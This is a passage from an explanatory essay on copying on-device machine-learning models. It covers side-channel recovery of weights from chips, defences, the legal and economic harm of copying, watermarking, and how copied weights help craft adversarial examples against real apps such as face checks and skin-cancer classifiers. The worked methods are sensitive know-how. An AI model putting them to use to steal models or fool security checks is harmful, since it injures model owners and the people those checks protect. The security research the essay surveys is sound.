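A chip stores numbers as bits. It tends to draw slightly more power when more of those bits are 1, or when more of them change at once. The changing current also gives off a weak electromagnetic signal. Someone who knows the input to a network can guess a weight, calculate the numbers the chip would process if the guess were right, and compare the power use or signal those numbers would produce with measurements.

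Suppose a chip multiplies a hidden weight by the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7, and its power draw depends only on how many 1s each product has in binary.

| Input | Result if the weight is 2 | Number of 1s | Result if the weight is 3 | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (binary 10) | 1 | 3 (binary 11) | 2 |
| 3 | 6 (binary 110) | 2 | 9 (binary 1001) | 2 |
| 5 | 10 (binary 1010) | 2 | 15 (binary 1111) | 4 |
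| 7 | 14 (binary 1110) | 3 | 21 (binary 10101) | 3 |

If the power draw is low, medium, medium and high, the weight is more likely to be 2 than 3. On a real chip, thousands of other operations hide this difference, so researchers record many runs with different inputs and look for the guess that best fits all the recordings. Each recording is called a trace, and researchers usually measure how hard an attack is by the number of traces it needs.

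Some guesses are hard to tell apart even with many traces. A weight of 4 would produce 4, 12, 20 and 28. In binary, these are the results for a weight of 2 with an extra zero at the end, so both weights give the same number of 1s every time. An attacker can usually still tell them apart because the chip adds each product to a running total, and the totals differ in more than a final zero. But the attacker can predict the running total only after working out the earlier weights, so the attack has to go through the network in order, and an early mistake can cause later ones.

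Cryptographers developed these techniques in the 1990s to recover secret keys from smart cards. Most research on neural networks adapts them to recover weights instead of pieces of a key.

### Small networks on microcontrollers

Batina and colleagues ran small networks on an 8-bit and a 32-bit microcontroller, fed them known random inputs, and recorded the chips' timing and electromagnetic emissions. From these measurements they worked out the number of layers, the units in each layer, the activation functions (the fixed operations, such as the ReLU, that follow each sum) and the weights. Timing was enough to identify the activation functions, because those that need exponentials and divisions take longer.

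They had opened the chips' packaging to get a clear signal, but argued that better antennas would make this unnecessary. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) judges the results less favorably, listing the recovery of weights on the 32-bit chip as unsuccessful and noting that the attack did not recover biases.

*CSI Neural Network*, a 2018 preprint by Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, also reported that someone who knows a network's architecture could recover its input from a single measurement. This threatens the device's user rather than the model owner.

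### Layer settings on Google's Edge TPU

Microcontrollers do one thing at a time, which makes their emissions fairly easy to interpret. Kurian and colleagues studied a harder target, Google's Edge TPU, a chip built to run neural networks on small devices. Google has not published how it works inside. They reported 99.91% accuracy in recovering settings such as the type of each layer, its number of units, the size of its filters and its activation function. They did not try to recover any weights, so this figure is not the share of a model they could steal.

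The method builds up the architecture one layer at a time. For each layer, the researchers ran candidate settings on the same kind of chip and looked for the one whose emissions best matched the target's. Each layer had 5,530 possible settings and took about 3 hours. At that rate, the smallest of their 18 test models, with 28 layers, would take three and a half days, and the largest, with 242 layers, about a month.

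The researchers got every setting right in 14 of the 18 models. The mistakes in the other four were small. In one model with 308 settings, for example, they estimated a layer's size at 963 units when it was 965.

The accuracy figure depends on a generous assumption that the attacker would correctly guess how some layers are connected. In 17 of the 18 models, some layers combine the outputs of several earlier layers, and an attacker cannot tell which ones from the emissions. Kurian and colleagues found a way to identify the sources for layers that add their inputs together, but it requires setting some of the target's weights to zero, and they left open how an attacker would do that. The method did not work for layers that join their inputs end to end. Many designs are public, so attackers may often guess correctly, but in those cases they may not need the measurements.

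### Weights on Nvidia's Jetson devices

In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered weights from two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano. They describe this as the first recovery of weights from a graphics processor through physical measurements.

The attacker in this study must be able to open the device and record its emissions over millions of runs with known inputs. They must also already know the model's architecture and have an identical device on which to study how the weights affect the emissions. A customer who buys two of the product could realistically meet these requirements. When Horvath and colleagues reported the problem, Nvidia acknowledged it and recommended following its guidelines on preventing physical access, which does little to help a company whose customers are the potential copiers.

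The target was EfficientNet, a well-known image classifier. The results differed between the two devices, partly because they stored the weights in different formats.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 8-bit integer |
| Time to collect traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align traces | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Time per weight afterwards | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
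| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Layers reached | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |

The main obstacle is the six minutes needed to extract each weight. At that rate, a million weights would take one machine about 11 years. The work divides easily, so 100 machines could finish in about six weeks. Horvath and colleagues said extracting a full model was beyond their computing resources but not beyond those of a well-funded company or state.

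The attack on the Orin Nano stopped after one layer for a different reason. In later layers, the chip combines four 8-bit weights in one step, so an attacker has to guess all four together, from about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256 values.

Another weakness is that these tests used random weights instead of trained ones. Horvath and colleagues expected that attacking deeper layers would not require more traces. If that were true, copying a whole model would mainly require money for computers.

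### Simulating an attack on a whole network

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, published in November 2026, tests that expectation and finds it wrong. Several of the researchers had also worked on *BarraCUDA*. They simulated an attacker who can see, without noise, exactly how many bits are 1 or change at each step. They tried to recover every layer of trained networks, using each recovered weight to find the next.

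| Target | Layers | Size | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES cipher | 1 (first round only) | 16 bytes of key | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
| VGG-11, an image classifier | 11 | 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

For the networks, these are the numbers needed to make a copy as accurate as the original. An exact copy is much harder. Even for the eight-layer network, 150,000 perfect traces left some weights wrong.

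Depth seems to matter far more than size. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, but the attack on ResNet-18 failed near the end, after about 2,400 hours of graphics processor time, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent. Within VGG-11, the second layer needed 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. The researchers conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. That conclusion is based on only three networks, although the figures for individual layers are consistent with it.

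A small amount of noise raised the number of traces needed for the eight-layer network about a hundredfold. To find a realistic level, the researchers added noise to a simulation of the *BarraCUDA* experiment until the simulated results matched the published ones. The simulation used random weights and gave the attack the correct earlier weights at each step. The attack recovered about 86% of the first layer's weights and 76% of the second's.

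They then repeated it on a trained EfficientNet, without supplying the earlier weights. Even with 12.24 million traces, the attack got only 33.9% of the first layer's weights and 1.74% of the second's exactly right.

This noise level is an indirect estimate based on one set of measurements, and better instruments would lower it. The simulated attack also used only one position in the image at a time. An image classifier applies the same weights at many positions, so a real trace contains many clues about each weight. I expect combining these clues would help an attacker deal with noise, but it could not fix the problems that appear even with perfect measurements.

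### Rounding and falling variety

The researchers trace those problems to two differences between a network and a cipher. The first is rounding. Networks like these use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a chip keeps three, and its running total is 812. Adding 0.731 gives 812.731, which the chip rounds to 813. Adding 0.732 also gives 813 after rounding. If those two products came from neighbouring guesses at a weight, the chip would hold the same number either way, and no measurement could show which guess was right.

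In the 16-bit format that the researchers studied, the correct value for the second weight in a sum and its closest rival gave identical totals for about half of the inputs. The share approached 100% later in the sum, because the total tends to grow while the individual products do not. An attacker can use only the inputs for which the totals differ. Attacks on AES avoid this problem because AES uses exact arithmetic and scrambles its data so thoroughly that a slightly wrong guess produces completely different predictions.

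The second difference is that data becomes less varied as it moves through a network. A classifier discards detail, so that a thousand different photographs of cats all end up as "cat". The attack needs varied data because it distinguishes between guesses at a weight's value by measuring how the weight acts on many different numbers. In the deeper layers, some weights receive only a few distinct values. A weight that always receives zero has no effect on the total, so the attack cannot recover it.

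This also explains why random weights are a poor test. When the researchers gave the eight-layer network random weights like those in *BarraCUDA*, the numbers inside it grew past the largest value the format can hold, and the attack failed completely in the deeper layers. With trained weights it got much further, especially when the inputs were ordinary photographs instead of random pixels. Results on random weights can therefore understate how well the attack works on deep layers in a perfect simulation, and overstate how well it works on shallow layers under realistic noise.

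### Why a working copy is easier

The rounding that hides a weight's exact value from the copier also makes that value less important. If 0.731 and 0.732 both lead to 813, the model will usually behave the same with either. A weight whose input is always zero can have any value without changing the output.

Larger errors often disappear too. If a mistake changes a unit's total from −3 to −2, the ReLU turns both into 0. When the researchers changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of the later totals in the same sum were soon identical to the originals. This is why 5,000 noise-free traces were enough for a working copy of the eight-layer network, although 150,000 were too few for an exact one. The working copy was as useful as the original for making adversarial examples.

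An attack that recovers only some of a model's layers may still help the attacker. The researchers kept the early layers they had recovered and trained the rest. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer labelled images they needed to get close to the original's accuracy. A company therefore can't assume that its model is safe just because nobody can recover the last layer.

### One exact weight in 171 traces

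*Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, October 2026) recovered all 32 bits of a weight from a network on a microcontroller. The attack succeeded 99% of the time with 171 traces and every time with 263 or more.

Fillo and colleagues did this by profiling, which means studying a device whose weights the attacker controls before measuring the target. They first recorded 50,000 traces with known random weights to learn how each kind of result affects the power draw. The 171 traces are in addition to these.

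This weight was the first of only 67 in the network. It was the easiest to attack, since the researchers chose the number it was multiplied by and there was no running total to cause rounding. The doubling problem remained, as the true weight was 1.43 and the strongest wrong candidates were values such as half, a quarter and a sixteenth of it. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* describes the same ambiguity and predicts that it will be a serious difficulty in noisy conditions. Profiling seems to have overcome it, at least on a slow chip that did its floating-point arithmetic in software.

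The profiling and the attack also used the same board, reprogrammed in between. A real attacker would have to profile one device and attack another, and no two chips behave identically. Fillo and colleagues leave attacks across devices, and on deeper layers, to future work. Their result shows that an attacker can extract more information from each trace, which would make the early layers of small networks easier to copy. It is not evidence about how fast the difficulty grows with depth.

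### Defences and what they cost

Metal shielding protects against someone picking up the signal from a distance, but an owner who can open the case can remove the shield. Designers can instead add electrical noise, which forces the attacker to collect more traces.

Other defences change how the chip does the calculation. In shuffling, the chip multiplies in a different random order each time, so the attacker no longer knows when it uses each weight. In masking, the chip never handles the real weight. To multiply a weight of 2 by an input of 3, it might compute 59 × 3 = 177 and 57 × 3 = 171 separately, and subtract one from the other only at the end. It picks a new random number in place of 57 on every run, so neither multiplication on its own reveals anything about the weight. But masking at least doubles the number of multiplications, and Horvath and colleagues warn that the slowdown may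 be unacceptable in real-time systems.

They also suggest a defense with less overhead. Most chips start each running total at zero and add the bias at the end. Starting with the bias would force an attacker to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of possibilities from about 65,000 to 4.3 billion. This works for the 16-bit models they studied but not for the 8-bit ones, where the bias is in a different format from the running total.

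Most of these defences have to be designed into the chip or its software. In the 2026 version of *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues looked for one that would work on Edge TPUs people already own. They train several versions of each layer, with different weights but nearly the same accuracy, and the device randomly picks one version of each layer for every run. Ten layers with two versions each give 1,024 different networks, so traces from different runs no longer come from the same weights.

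| Network | Layers protected | Versions of each | Running time | Model size | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit reader | Both | 2 | 3.4 times | 2.3 times | +0.6 points |
| Small photo classifier | All | 2 | 2.6 times | 2.1 times | −0.5 points |
| EfficientNet | First two | 3 | 3.2 times | 1.04 times | −0.3 points |

The loss of accuracy is negligible, but tripling the running time could rule this out for a camera that has to keep up with live video.

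To measure the benefit, Kurian and colleagues used a standard test that compares traces from a fixed input with traces from random inputs. A score above 4.5 means that the emissions detectably depend on the data. In the digit reader, using two versions of each layer cut the second layer's peak score from 312 to 101, still far above the threshold. The first layer's score fell only from 155 to 152. The researchers attribute this to the input itself, which the defence does not hide.

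A stronger setting, with eight versions trained to be very different, brought the score below 4.5 for most of the second layer. However, that test used 20,000 traces, while the earlier one used 100,000. The score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so the smaller number alone would lower it by a factor of about 2.2, and a patient attacker could collect more. Kurian and colleagues also didn't try to recover any weights, protected or unprotected, so nobody knows how much longer a theft would take.

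*TPUXtract* proposes hiding the architecture by adding dummy operations, changing the order of layers between runs, or running other work on the chip at the same time. The researchers did not measure how much overhead these defenses would add.

### What this means for large models

Large language models are much deeper than any model in these experiments. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* notes that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers, compared with 21 in ResNet-18, and that its layers are more complicated. It concludes that current techniques are unlikely to work on such models. The number of weights is another obstacle. Recovering the 3 billion weights of a typical phone model at six minutes each would take more than 30,000 years on one machine, or more than three years on 10,000 machines.

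The attacks are improving, though. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked the specialised matrix units that newer Nvidia processors use for most of their neural-network arithmetic. On a Jetson Orin Nano, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network. They did this partly by combining several moments in each trace that depend on the same weight, which for one weight cut the number of traces needed to about 10,000. The weights were 8-bit integers, so the rounding problem did not arise. Many models for small devices use such integers, and *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* leaves open how much easier these models are to copy.

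Horvath and colleagues also measured a language model with about a billion weights, Llama 3.2 1B, running on a desktop graphics card. From a metre away, through glass, they detected signals that depended on the weights. They tried to identify one weight in each of three groups, assuming they already knew the seven weights before it, which left 5,106 possible values. After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first in one group, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. They call this a proof of concept with limited practical use. An attacker also can't freely choose the numbers that reach a language model's weights, which the attack on the small network required, because the model first turns words into fixed lists of numbers.

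The risk is greater when the base model is public. Developers often adapt such models with LoRA, which trains only a small set of additional weights, so a copier needs to recover only those weights. Horvath and colleagues see this as the most plausible route to stealing a language model through its emissions. But at the *BarraCUDA* rate, recovering even a million of these weights would take one machine 11 years. The weights are also typically spread through all the layers, including the deep ones that no attack has reached.

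No published measurement of power or emissions comes close to recovering the whole of a large model, so for these models the first step of the argument for remote inference depends on whether the device owner can read the weights directly.

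## What does an owner lose when a model is copied?

The second step of the argument for remote inference is that copying harms the model's owner. The owner still has the model and can keep selling it, so most of the harm is lost income. Sun and colleagues estimated in detail how much a copier saves, but that is a different amount from what the owner loses.

### What a copier saves

An app developer who needs a face recognition model can buy a licence or build a model. Sun and colleagues priced both options. Face++, a Chinese supplier, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that works offline on any number of devices. Under an online licence, each device must get authorisation from the supplier over the internet before it can use the model. Up to 10,000 of these authorisations cost $10,000 for software that locates facial features.

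To price the alternative, the researchers imagined five engineers working for a year with a research collection of about 750,000 face images.

| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 5 salaries of $145,000 | $725,000 |
| Labels | 750,000 at $0.012 each | $9,000 |
| Computing and storage | One rented machine, every hour of the year, at $4.284 an hour, plus 305 GB of storage at $0.14 per GB a month | $38,040 |
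| Total | | $772,040 |

Salaries make up 94% of the total, so the result depends almost entirely on the team's size and how long it works. Two engineers working for six months would cost $145,000. The estimate uses the lowest label price in a range that went up to $0.84. At the highest price, the same labels would cost $630,000. The estimate also leaves out the cost of collecting the images. Sun and colleagues call it conservative and elsewhere mention savings of millions of dollars, which is more than the total calculated here.

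Someone who copies a model would probably avoid most of the cost of developing it, whatever that cost was. More than 81% of the apps in the study contained models that someone could use directly, with ordinary inputs and common software.

### What the owner loses

The owner spent the $772,040 before anyone copied the model, and copying doesn't make the owner spend it again. The loss is how much less the owner earns because the copy is in circulation.

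Suppose a supplier has 20 customers who each pay $50,000 a year. If a hobbyist who would never have bought a licence copies the model, the supplier loses nothing. If one customer switches to a copy, the supplier loses $50,000 a year. If a rival sells the copied model for $30,000 a year and the supplier has to match that price to keep its customers, it loses $400,000 a year, which after two years adds up to more than the model cost to develop.

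Sun and colleagues also expect the main damage to come through prices, because a rival with no development costs can afford to charge less. They counted at least 215 apps competing in image recognition alone. A large supplier may lose little, though. They found eight SenseTime models for reading identity cards, each used by 21 apps on average, and valued a lost customer at $10,000 or more. If each use were a separate customer and all of them left, SenseTime would lose about $1.7 million at that minimum price. That is 0.2% of its 2019 revenue of $750 million, but a loss of that size could ruin a small company with one product.

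If each of the 60 cases of apps sharing a licence represented one unpaid offline licence, suppliers would be losing roughly $3 million to $12 million a year. The true loss could well be much smaller, since some of the sharing may have been legal and some developers would have done without the model rather than pay. Sun and colleagues point out that developers ship the licence file unprotected, so a copier can take it.

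The loss often falls on a company other than the one that left the model exposed. If an app developer licenses a model and protects it badly, the supplier loses the licensing fees, so the developer has little reason to pay for better protection.

A supplier also loses control over how people use its model. It can normally refuse a customer, cut off one who breaks the terms, or withdraw a faulty version, but it can do none of this with a copy. This loss of control is hard to price, but for face recognition it could matter more than the missed fees.

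### When a copy is worth little

Many models on devices started out as public ones. In the best available measurement, which Hu and colleagues cite, over 60% of models in apps resembled public ones in structure, though not necessarily in weights. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that developers may train a model from scratch, train a public one further or use a public one unchanged, but they don't estimate how common each is.

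When an owner adapts a public model, its investment is in the private data and the extra training. If starting from a public model let the five engineers in the estimate above finish in a month, the total would fall from $772,040 to about $73,000. The adapted model could still be worth far more if it depends on data nobody else can get, such as a hospital's scans.

A copy also becomes outdated, because it stays the same while the owner improves the original. This helps the owner a great deal when copying is slow. If recovering each weight from a chip's emissions takes six minutes, the owner may replace the model long before the copy is finished. It helps much less when the model is a file in an app, since every update also gives the copier the latest weights.

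Finally, customers may have a free substitute, such as an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download the weights. If customers value a proprietary model at $50,000 and a free alternative at $45,000, the owner can charge only about $5,000, and can't lose much more than that per customer to a thief. General-purpose language models have several free alternatives. A model that reads Chinese identity cards probably has fewer, and the licence fees suggest that companies were willing to pay for such models.

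### A copied model in court

The surveys of apps confirmed no thefts, but a court in Beijing has since found that one company used another's model.

In June 2020, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, launched an effect that turned users' faces into comic characters in real time. Fifty days later, another company, Yiruike, launched a similar effect in its app B612, and Douyin sued. *科技法治典型案例集*, a collection of technology cases published by a Beijing government-affairs office (中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室), describes how the court compared the two effects. The images matched in style, small details and even flaws. Experts found that the models had much the same structure, layer data and activation functions. Yiruike replied that it had commissioned its model from another firm, but could not produce evidence of the development work.

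The court awarded Douyin 1.5 million yuan (about $210,000) in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs, less than a third of the 5 million or more Douyin had asked for. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the decision on 31 March 2025. According to National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025), the judges recognized two of the harms above, holding that Yiruike had saved the time and money needed to draw training data and train a model, and that its effect drew users away from Douyin's. The Supreme People's Court chose the case as an example for other courts to follow.

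None of these accounts explains how Yiruike got the model, so the case doesn't show that anyone took it from a phone. The legal basis was also fairly narrow. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the court protected the model under a general clause of China's unfair-competition law, not under copyright law. The Beijing collection warns judges against applying that clause too broadly and treats similarities that come from public research or legitimate improvements as lawful.

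### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

In the US, AI companies are turning to trade-secret suits partly because other kinds of intellectual property protect AI poorly, according to lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. These suits often concern former employees. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed an xAI suit against OpenAI in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take its secrets. A device owner is in a very different position from an employee, because the owner bought the device and downloaded the app lawfully.

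The federal statute, in govinfo's *Title 18*, sets two conditions for a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. An unencrypted model in a free app may well fail both conditions.

An encrypted model is more likely to qualify as a trade secret, but the owner must also show that the copier used improper means. These include theft, bribery and breaking a duty of secrecy, but the statute expressly excludes reverse engineering. It is unclear whether a court would apply that exclusion to someone who copies decrypted weights out of memory, because reverse engineering usually means working out how a product works, and a copier can take the weights without understanding them.

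The exclusion does not help someone who got the weights another way. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses*, a defendant can't escape conviction by arguing that reverse engineering could have revealed the secret. A rival who bribes an employee for the weights therefore can't defend itself by pointing out that the app also contained them.

If the owner wins, the statute allows damages based on the amounts discussed above. The owner can recover its actual loss, plus any gain to the copier that the loss doesn't already include. Alternatively, the court can order the copier to pay a reasonable royalty, which for a face recognition model might resemble the Face++ licence fee. If the copying was deliberate and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount in addition.

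EU rules are similar. Article 3 of the trade secrets directive allows people to obtain a secret by studying, disassembling or testing a publicly available product. They can do the same with a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid legal duty not to.

The preamble of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) acknowledges that in some industries, competitors can easily reverse-engineer a product once it is on the market and then profit from the innovator's work. The directive leaves this problem to national laws on unfair competition, so a European owner might have to rely on an argument like Douyin's if a rival took its model from an app.

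The owner can also lose trade secret protection if a copier posts the weights online and they become widely known. The owner can still sue the copier if the copying was unlawful, but may have no claim against people who download the weights later.

### Copyright, contracts and digital locks

Copyright would help owners more, because it restricts copying itself, even by someone who obtained the product honestly, but it is unsettled whether it covers weights. The main argument against coverage is that an algorithm sets the weights, while copyright generally requires a human author. A US appeals court confirmed that requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, although the case concerned a picture made by an AI system. The argument for coverage is that people choose the training data and design the network, and that the weights work as part of a computer program, which copyright protects.

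The Douyin ruling doesn't settle whether copyright protects weights, even in China, because the published accounts don't make clear whether Douyin claimed copyright in the weights or only in things like the images. Copyright in the app's ordinary code is much clearer, so someone who copies a whole app to run its model probably infringes copyright even if the weights aren't protected.

An owner can also forbid copying in the app's terms of use. Under the EU directive, a contract can rule out reverse engineering, but other laws can limit such contracts. EU software law, for example, overrides terms that would stop a lawful user from studying how a program behaves as it runs. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so it doesn't bind a stranger who gets the model from a user who extracted it. To enforce the terms, the owner must first find out which of perhaps ten million users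 broke them.

The US and the EU also prohibit bypassing technical protection, such as encryption, that controls access to copyrighted works. The US rule, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, has exceptions, including some for security research and for making programs work together. The rule helps a model owner only if the encryption protects something that copyright covers. An owner who encrypts the weights and the app's code together may therefore have a stronger claim than one who encrypts only the weights.

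Encryption may therefore help the owner more in a lawsuit than in preventing copying. The owner can cite it as evidence of reasonable measures to keep the model secret, and extracting an encrypted model may be illegal in itself.

### Proving that a model is a copy

To enforce any of these rights, the owner has to show that the suspect model came from its own. Douyin could compare the internals of the two models, but a rival may prevent this by encrypting its copy or running it on a server. A watermark lets the owner test a suspect model using only its inputs and outputs. The owner trains its own model to give a particular wrong answer whenever the input contains a secret mark, such as a small square in the corner of an image. A model that recognises banknotes might then read a 20-euro note with the square as a 50. An independently developed model would be unlikely to make that mistake consistently.

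Many app developers don't know how to add a watermark, so Huang and colleagues designed THEMIS to let app stores do it for them. The system takes the model out of a finished app, converts it into an editable form, changes some of the weights so that the model responds to the mark, and puts it back. The store records the marks and the expected answers, which it can use to check other apps for stolen models.

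THEMIS worked on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play (81.14%), meaning the app still ran and the model gave the planned answer to marked inputs. It failed on apps that resisted modification and on some with encrypted models. The researchers had to recover an encrypted model before they could watermark it, and they recovered 19 of 21. Sun and colleagues' earlier method recovered only 7 of the same 21. The sample is small, but the result suggests that file encryption protects models less well than the earlier study implied.

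The researchers measured the loss of accuracy on laboratory models, not on those 327 apps. They used three common image classifiers and four sets of images, for 12 combinations in total.

| Data available for adding the watermark | Marked images that got the planned answer | Accuracy lost, in percentage points | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the original images | 80% to 90% | 3.5 to 12.8 | 8.1 |
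| A tenth of the training images | 87% to 95% | 1.9 to 6.7 | 4.3 |
| All the training images | 93% to 99% | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.4 |

The averages are calculated from the published results. The watermark seems reliable. The researchers treat a model as a copy if it gives the planned answer at least 40% of the time, and every watermarked model gave it far more often.

The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem. An app store normally doesn't have the developer's training images, although it can sometimes collect similar ones from the internet. A developer who has them could lose less than a point of accuracy, but could also have added a watermark during training, without THEMIS. One of the apps the researchers watermarked without matching data recognises skin cancer. If its accuracy fell by 8 points, the average drop for the laboratory models, few developers would accept that to make a future lawsuit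 easier.

A watermark is also a weakness deliberately built into the model. In one of the apps, the mark made the model classify a stop sign as a sign for a bumpy road. Anyone who discovered the mark could use it to fool the genuine app.

A copier might try to remove the watermark. Huang and colleagues tested three methods of training an imitation from a watermarked model, and the watermark survived all of them. They didn't test pruning, which removes weights that contribute little, or further training of the copied model itself, reasoning that models in phone formats are read-only. But THEMIS works by making such models editable, and a copier could presumably do the same.

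Even a watermark that nobody can remove does not prevent copying. It helps only if the owner finds the copy and can send it inputs, so a company that uses a stolen model internally may never be caught. THEMIS also puts the same mark in every download of an app, so a match can't identify the user who leaked the model. A match can show that the model was copied but not that the copying was illegal, since a court may accept that the copier reverse-engineered the app lawfully.

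## How do copied weights help someone fool the model?

Copying can also harm people other than the model's owner. If a bank's app uses a model to check faces, someone who can fool that model may be able to pass as a customer. To fool it, they need an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that the model gets wrong. Having the weights makes the right alterations much easier to find.

### Finding the changes that matter

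Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying three input numbers by the weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8 and adding up the results. An attacker wants a higher score but can change each input by only 0.1. With the copied weights, they know to raise the first and third inputs and lower the second, which adds 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.8) = 0.16. Without the weights, they would have to guess. Raising all three inputs, for example, would add only 0.10.

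An increase of 0.16 may not change the answer, but real images have far more than three inputs. With 300 inputs and the same three weights repeating, changes of 0.001 each also add up to 0.16. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has 150,528 inputs. Changing each of them by 0.001 in the worst direction would move the score by about 80. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.2. So changes too small for a person to notice can reverse a model's answer, though random noise of the same strength rarely does.

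The weights of a real network determine how steeply its score rises or falls as each input changes, even though the score is not a simple weighted sum. These slopes make up the gradient. The toy network that reports a face above a score of 2 gives 2.5 for the inputs 3 and 1. Its second unit outputs zero, so only the first unit affects the score, with incoming weights 2 and −1 and outgoing weight 0.5. The slopes are therefore 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the first input and 0.5 × −1 = −0.5 for the second. Lowering the first input by 0.35 and raising the second by 0.35 reduces the score to 1.975, so the network no longer reports a face. Bigger changes can switch units on or off, which alters the slopes, so attackers usually take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

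An attacker with black-box access can estimate the gradient by changing one input at a time and watching the score. For the 224 by 224 image, this would take about 150,000 queries per step. If the model returns only a label, most small changes don't alter the output. More efficient methods exist, but they are still slow. *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that attacks took about 10 minutes per model on average with white-box methods and 69 minutes with black-box ones.

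### Attacks on models from real apps

Deng and colleagues collected 62,583 Android apps between May 2020 and October 2021 and found 245 distinct models in 568 of them. They tried nine published attack methods, six white-box and three black-box. Each method could change any colour value in an image by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. They counted a model as defeated if at least one method fooled it on 80% of the test images.

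Without adaptation, the methods defeated only 16 of the 245 models (6.5%). For most of the others, the researchers first had to work out how the app prepared its inputs and what the model's outputs meant. After that, the total rose to 116 (47%).

| What the researchers had to do first | Models | Defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 16 (76%) |
| Work out the inputs and outputs | 156 | 80 (51%) |
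| Recover the model from a running app | 27 | 7 (26%) |
| Query the model inside the app, without its weights | 41 | 13 (32%) |
| Total | 245 | 116 (47%) |

The 6.5% therefore mostly reflects missing information about the apps rather than how well the models resist attack. Even the 47% may be too low, because the researchers attacked only image models, and the 245 models seem to include some for sound and text.

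The most successful white-box method defeated 86 of the 204 models in the first three rows, while the most successful black-box method defeated 36.

A model is easier to fool when its developer started from a public one. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, fooled all ten apps they tried with adversarial examples made on similar public models. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, improved on this by also using the app's own model file to find out which public model the developer had started from and how much of it the developer had retrained. They then trained a close imitation and made their adversarial examples on that.

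Huang and Chen found models in Google's TensorFlow Lite format in 394 of 63,112 apps. Of these, 280 used only Google's standard models, which are the same in every app. Of the other 114, 53 had models adapted from public ones, and the attack succeeded against 38 of those 53 (71.7%). They attribute the failures to practical problems, such as a missing list of the model's categories or too few images of a rare disease, so the other 15 apps may be no harder to fool.

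The 71.7% is a share of apps, and Huang and Chen do not say how many images had to fool an app before they counted it. They give details for three apps. The attack worked on 47 of 50 melanoma photos in a skin cancer app, 38 of 50 stop signs in a driving app and 28 of 50 banknotes in an app for people with impaired vision. In laboratory tests on flower recognition, even the stronger version of the attack fooled three kinds of model on only 20% to 44% of images.

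### What the model's own weights add

Phone formats usually leave out the functions needed to calculate gradients, so Huang and Chen had to build an imitation even though they had the weights. In 2022, Deng and colleagues thought nobody could convert TensorFlow Lite models back. Zhou, Gao and colleagues converted them with a system called REOM, described in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024).

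They then measured how much the real weights help. For each of nine image classifiers, they made adversarial examples with the model's own weights and with a look-alike, a similar public model they had trained further for the same task. The table gives the average share of images that fooled the original classifier, with the range across the nine models in brackets. The averages are calculated from the published results for one of the two attack methods tested.

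| Overall size of the change | Using the model's own weights | Using a look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 36% (0.6% to 89%) | 1% (0% to 5%) |
| 0.1 | 51% (15% to 96%) | 5% (0.2% to 20%) |
| 1.0 | 99% (96% to 100%) | 17% (2% to 41%) |

The paper's headline result, a rise in success from 10% to 89% with changes a hundred times smaller, describes only one of the nine models. For four of the others, the smallest changes worked less than 3% of the time. But with the largest changes, the real weights worked far better for every model. The researchers describe even small changes as invisible to people.

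The weights help even more when the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. For example, someone trying to unlock another person's account has to make the face recognition system identify them as that person. At the largest size, such attacks succeeded 72% to 100% of the time with the real weights, and at most 11% of the time with a look-alike model.

Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe another system, TIM, that rebuilds phone models for testing. Its developers found that 47% of the commercial apps they tested were potentially vulnerable to adversarial examples.

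### Fooling a model without seeing its weights

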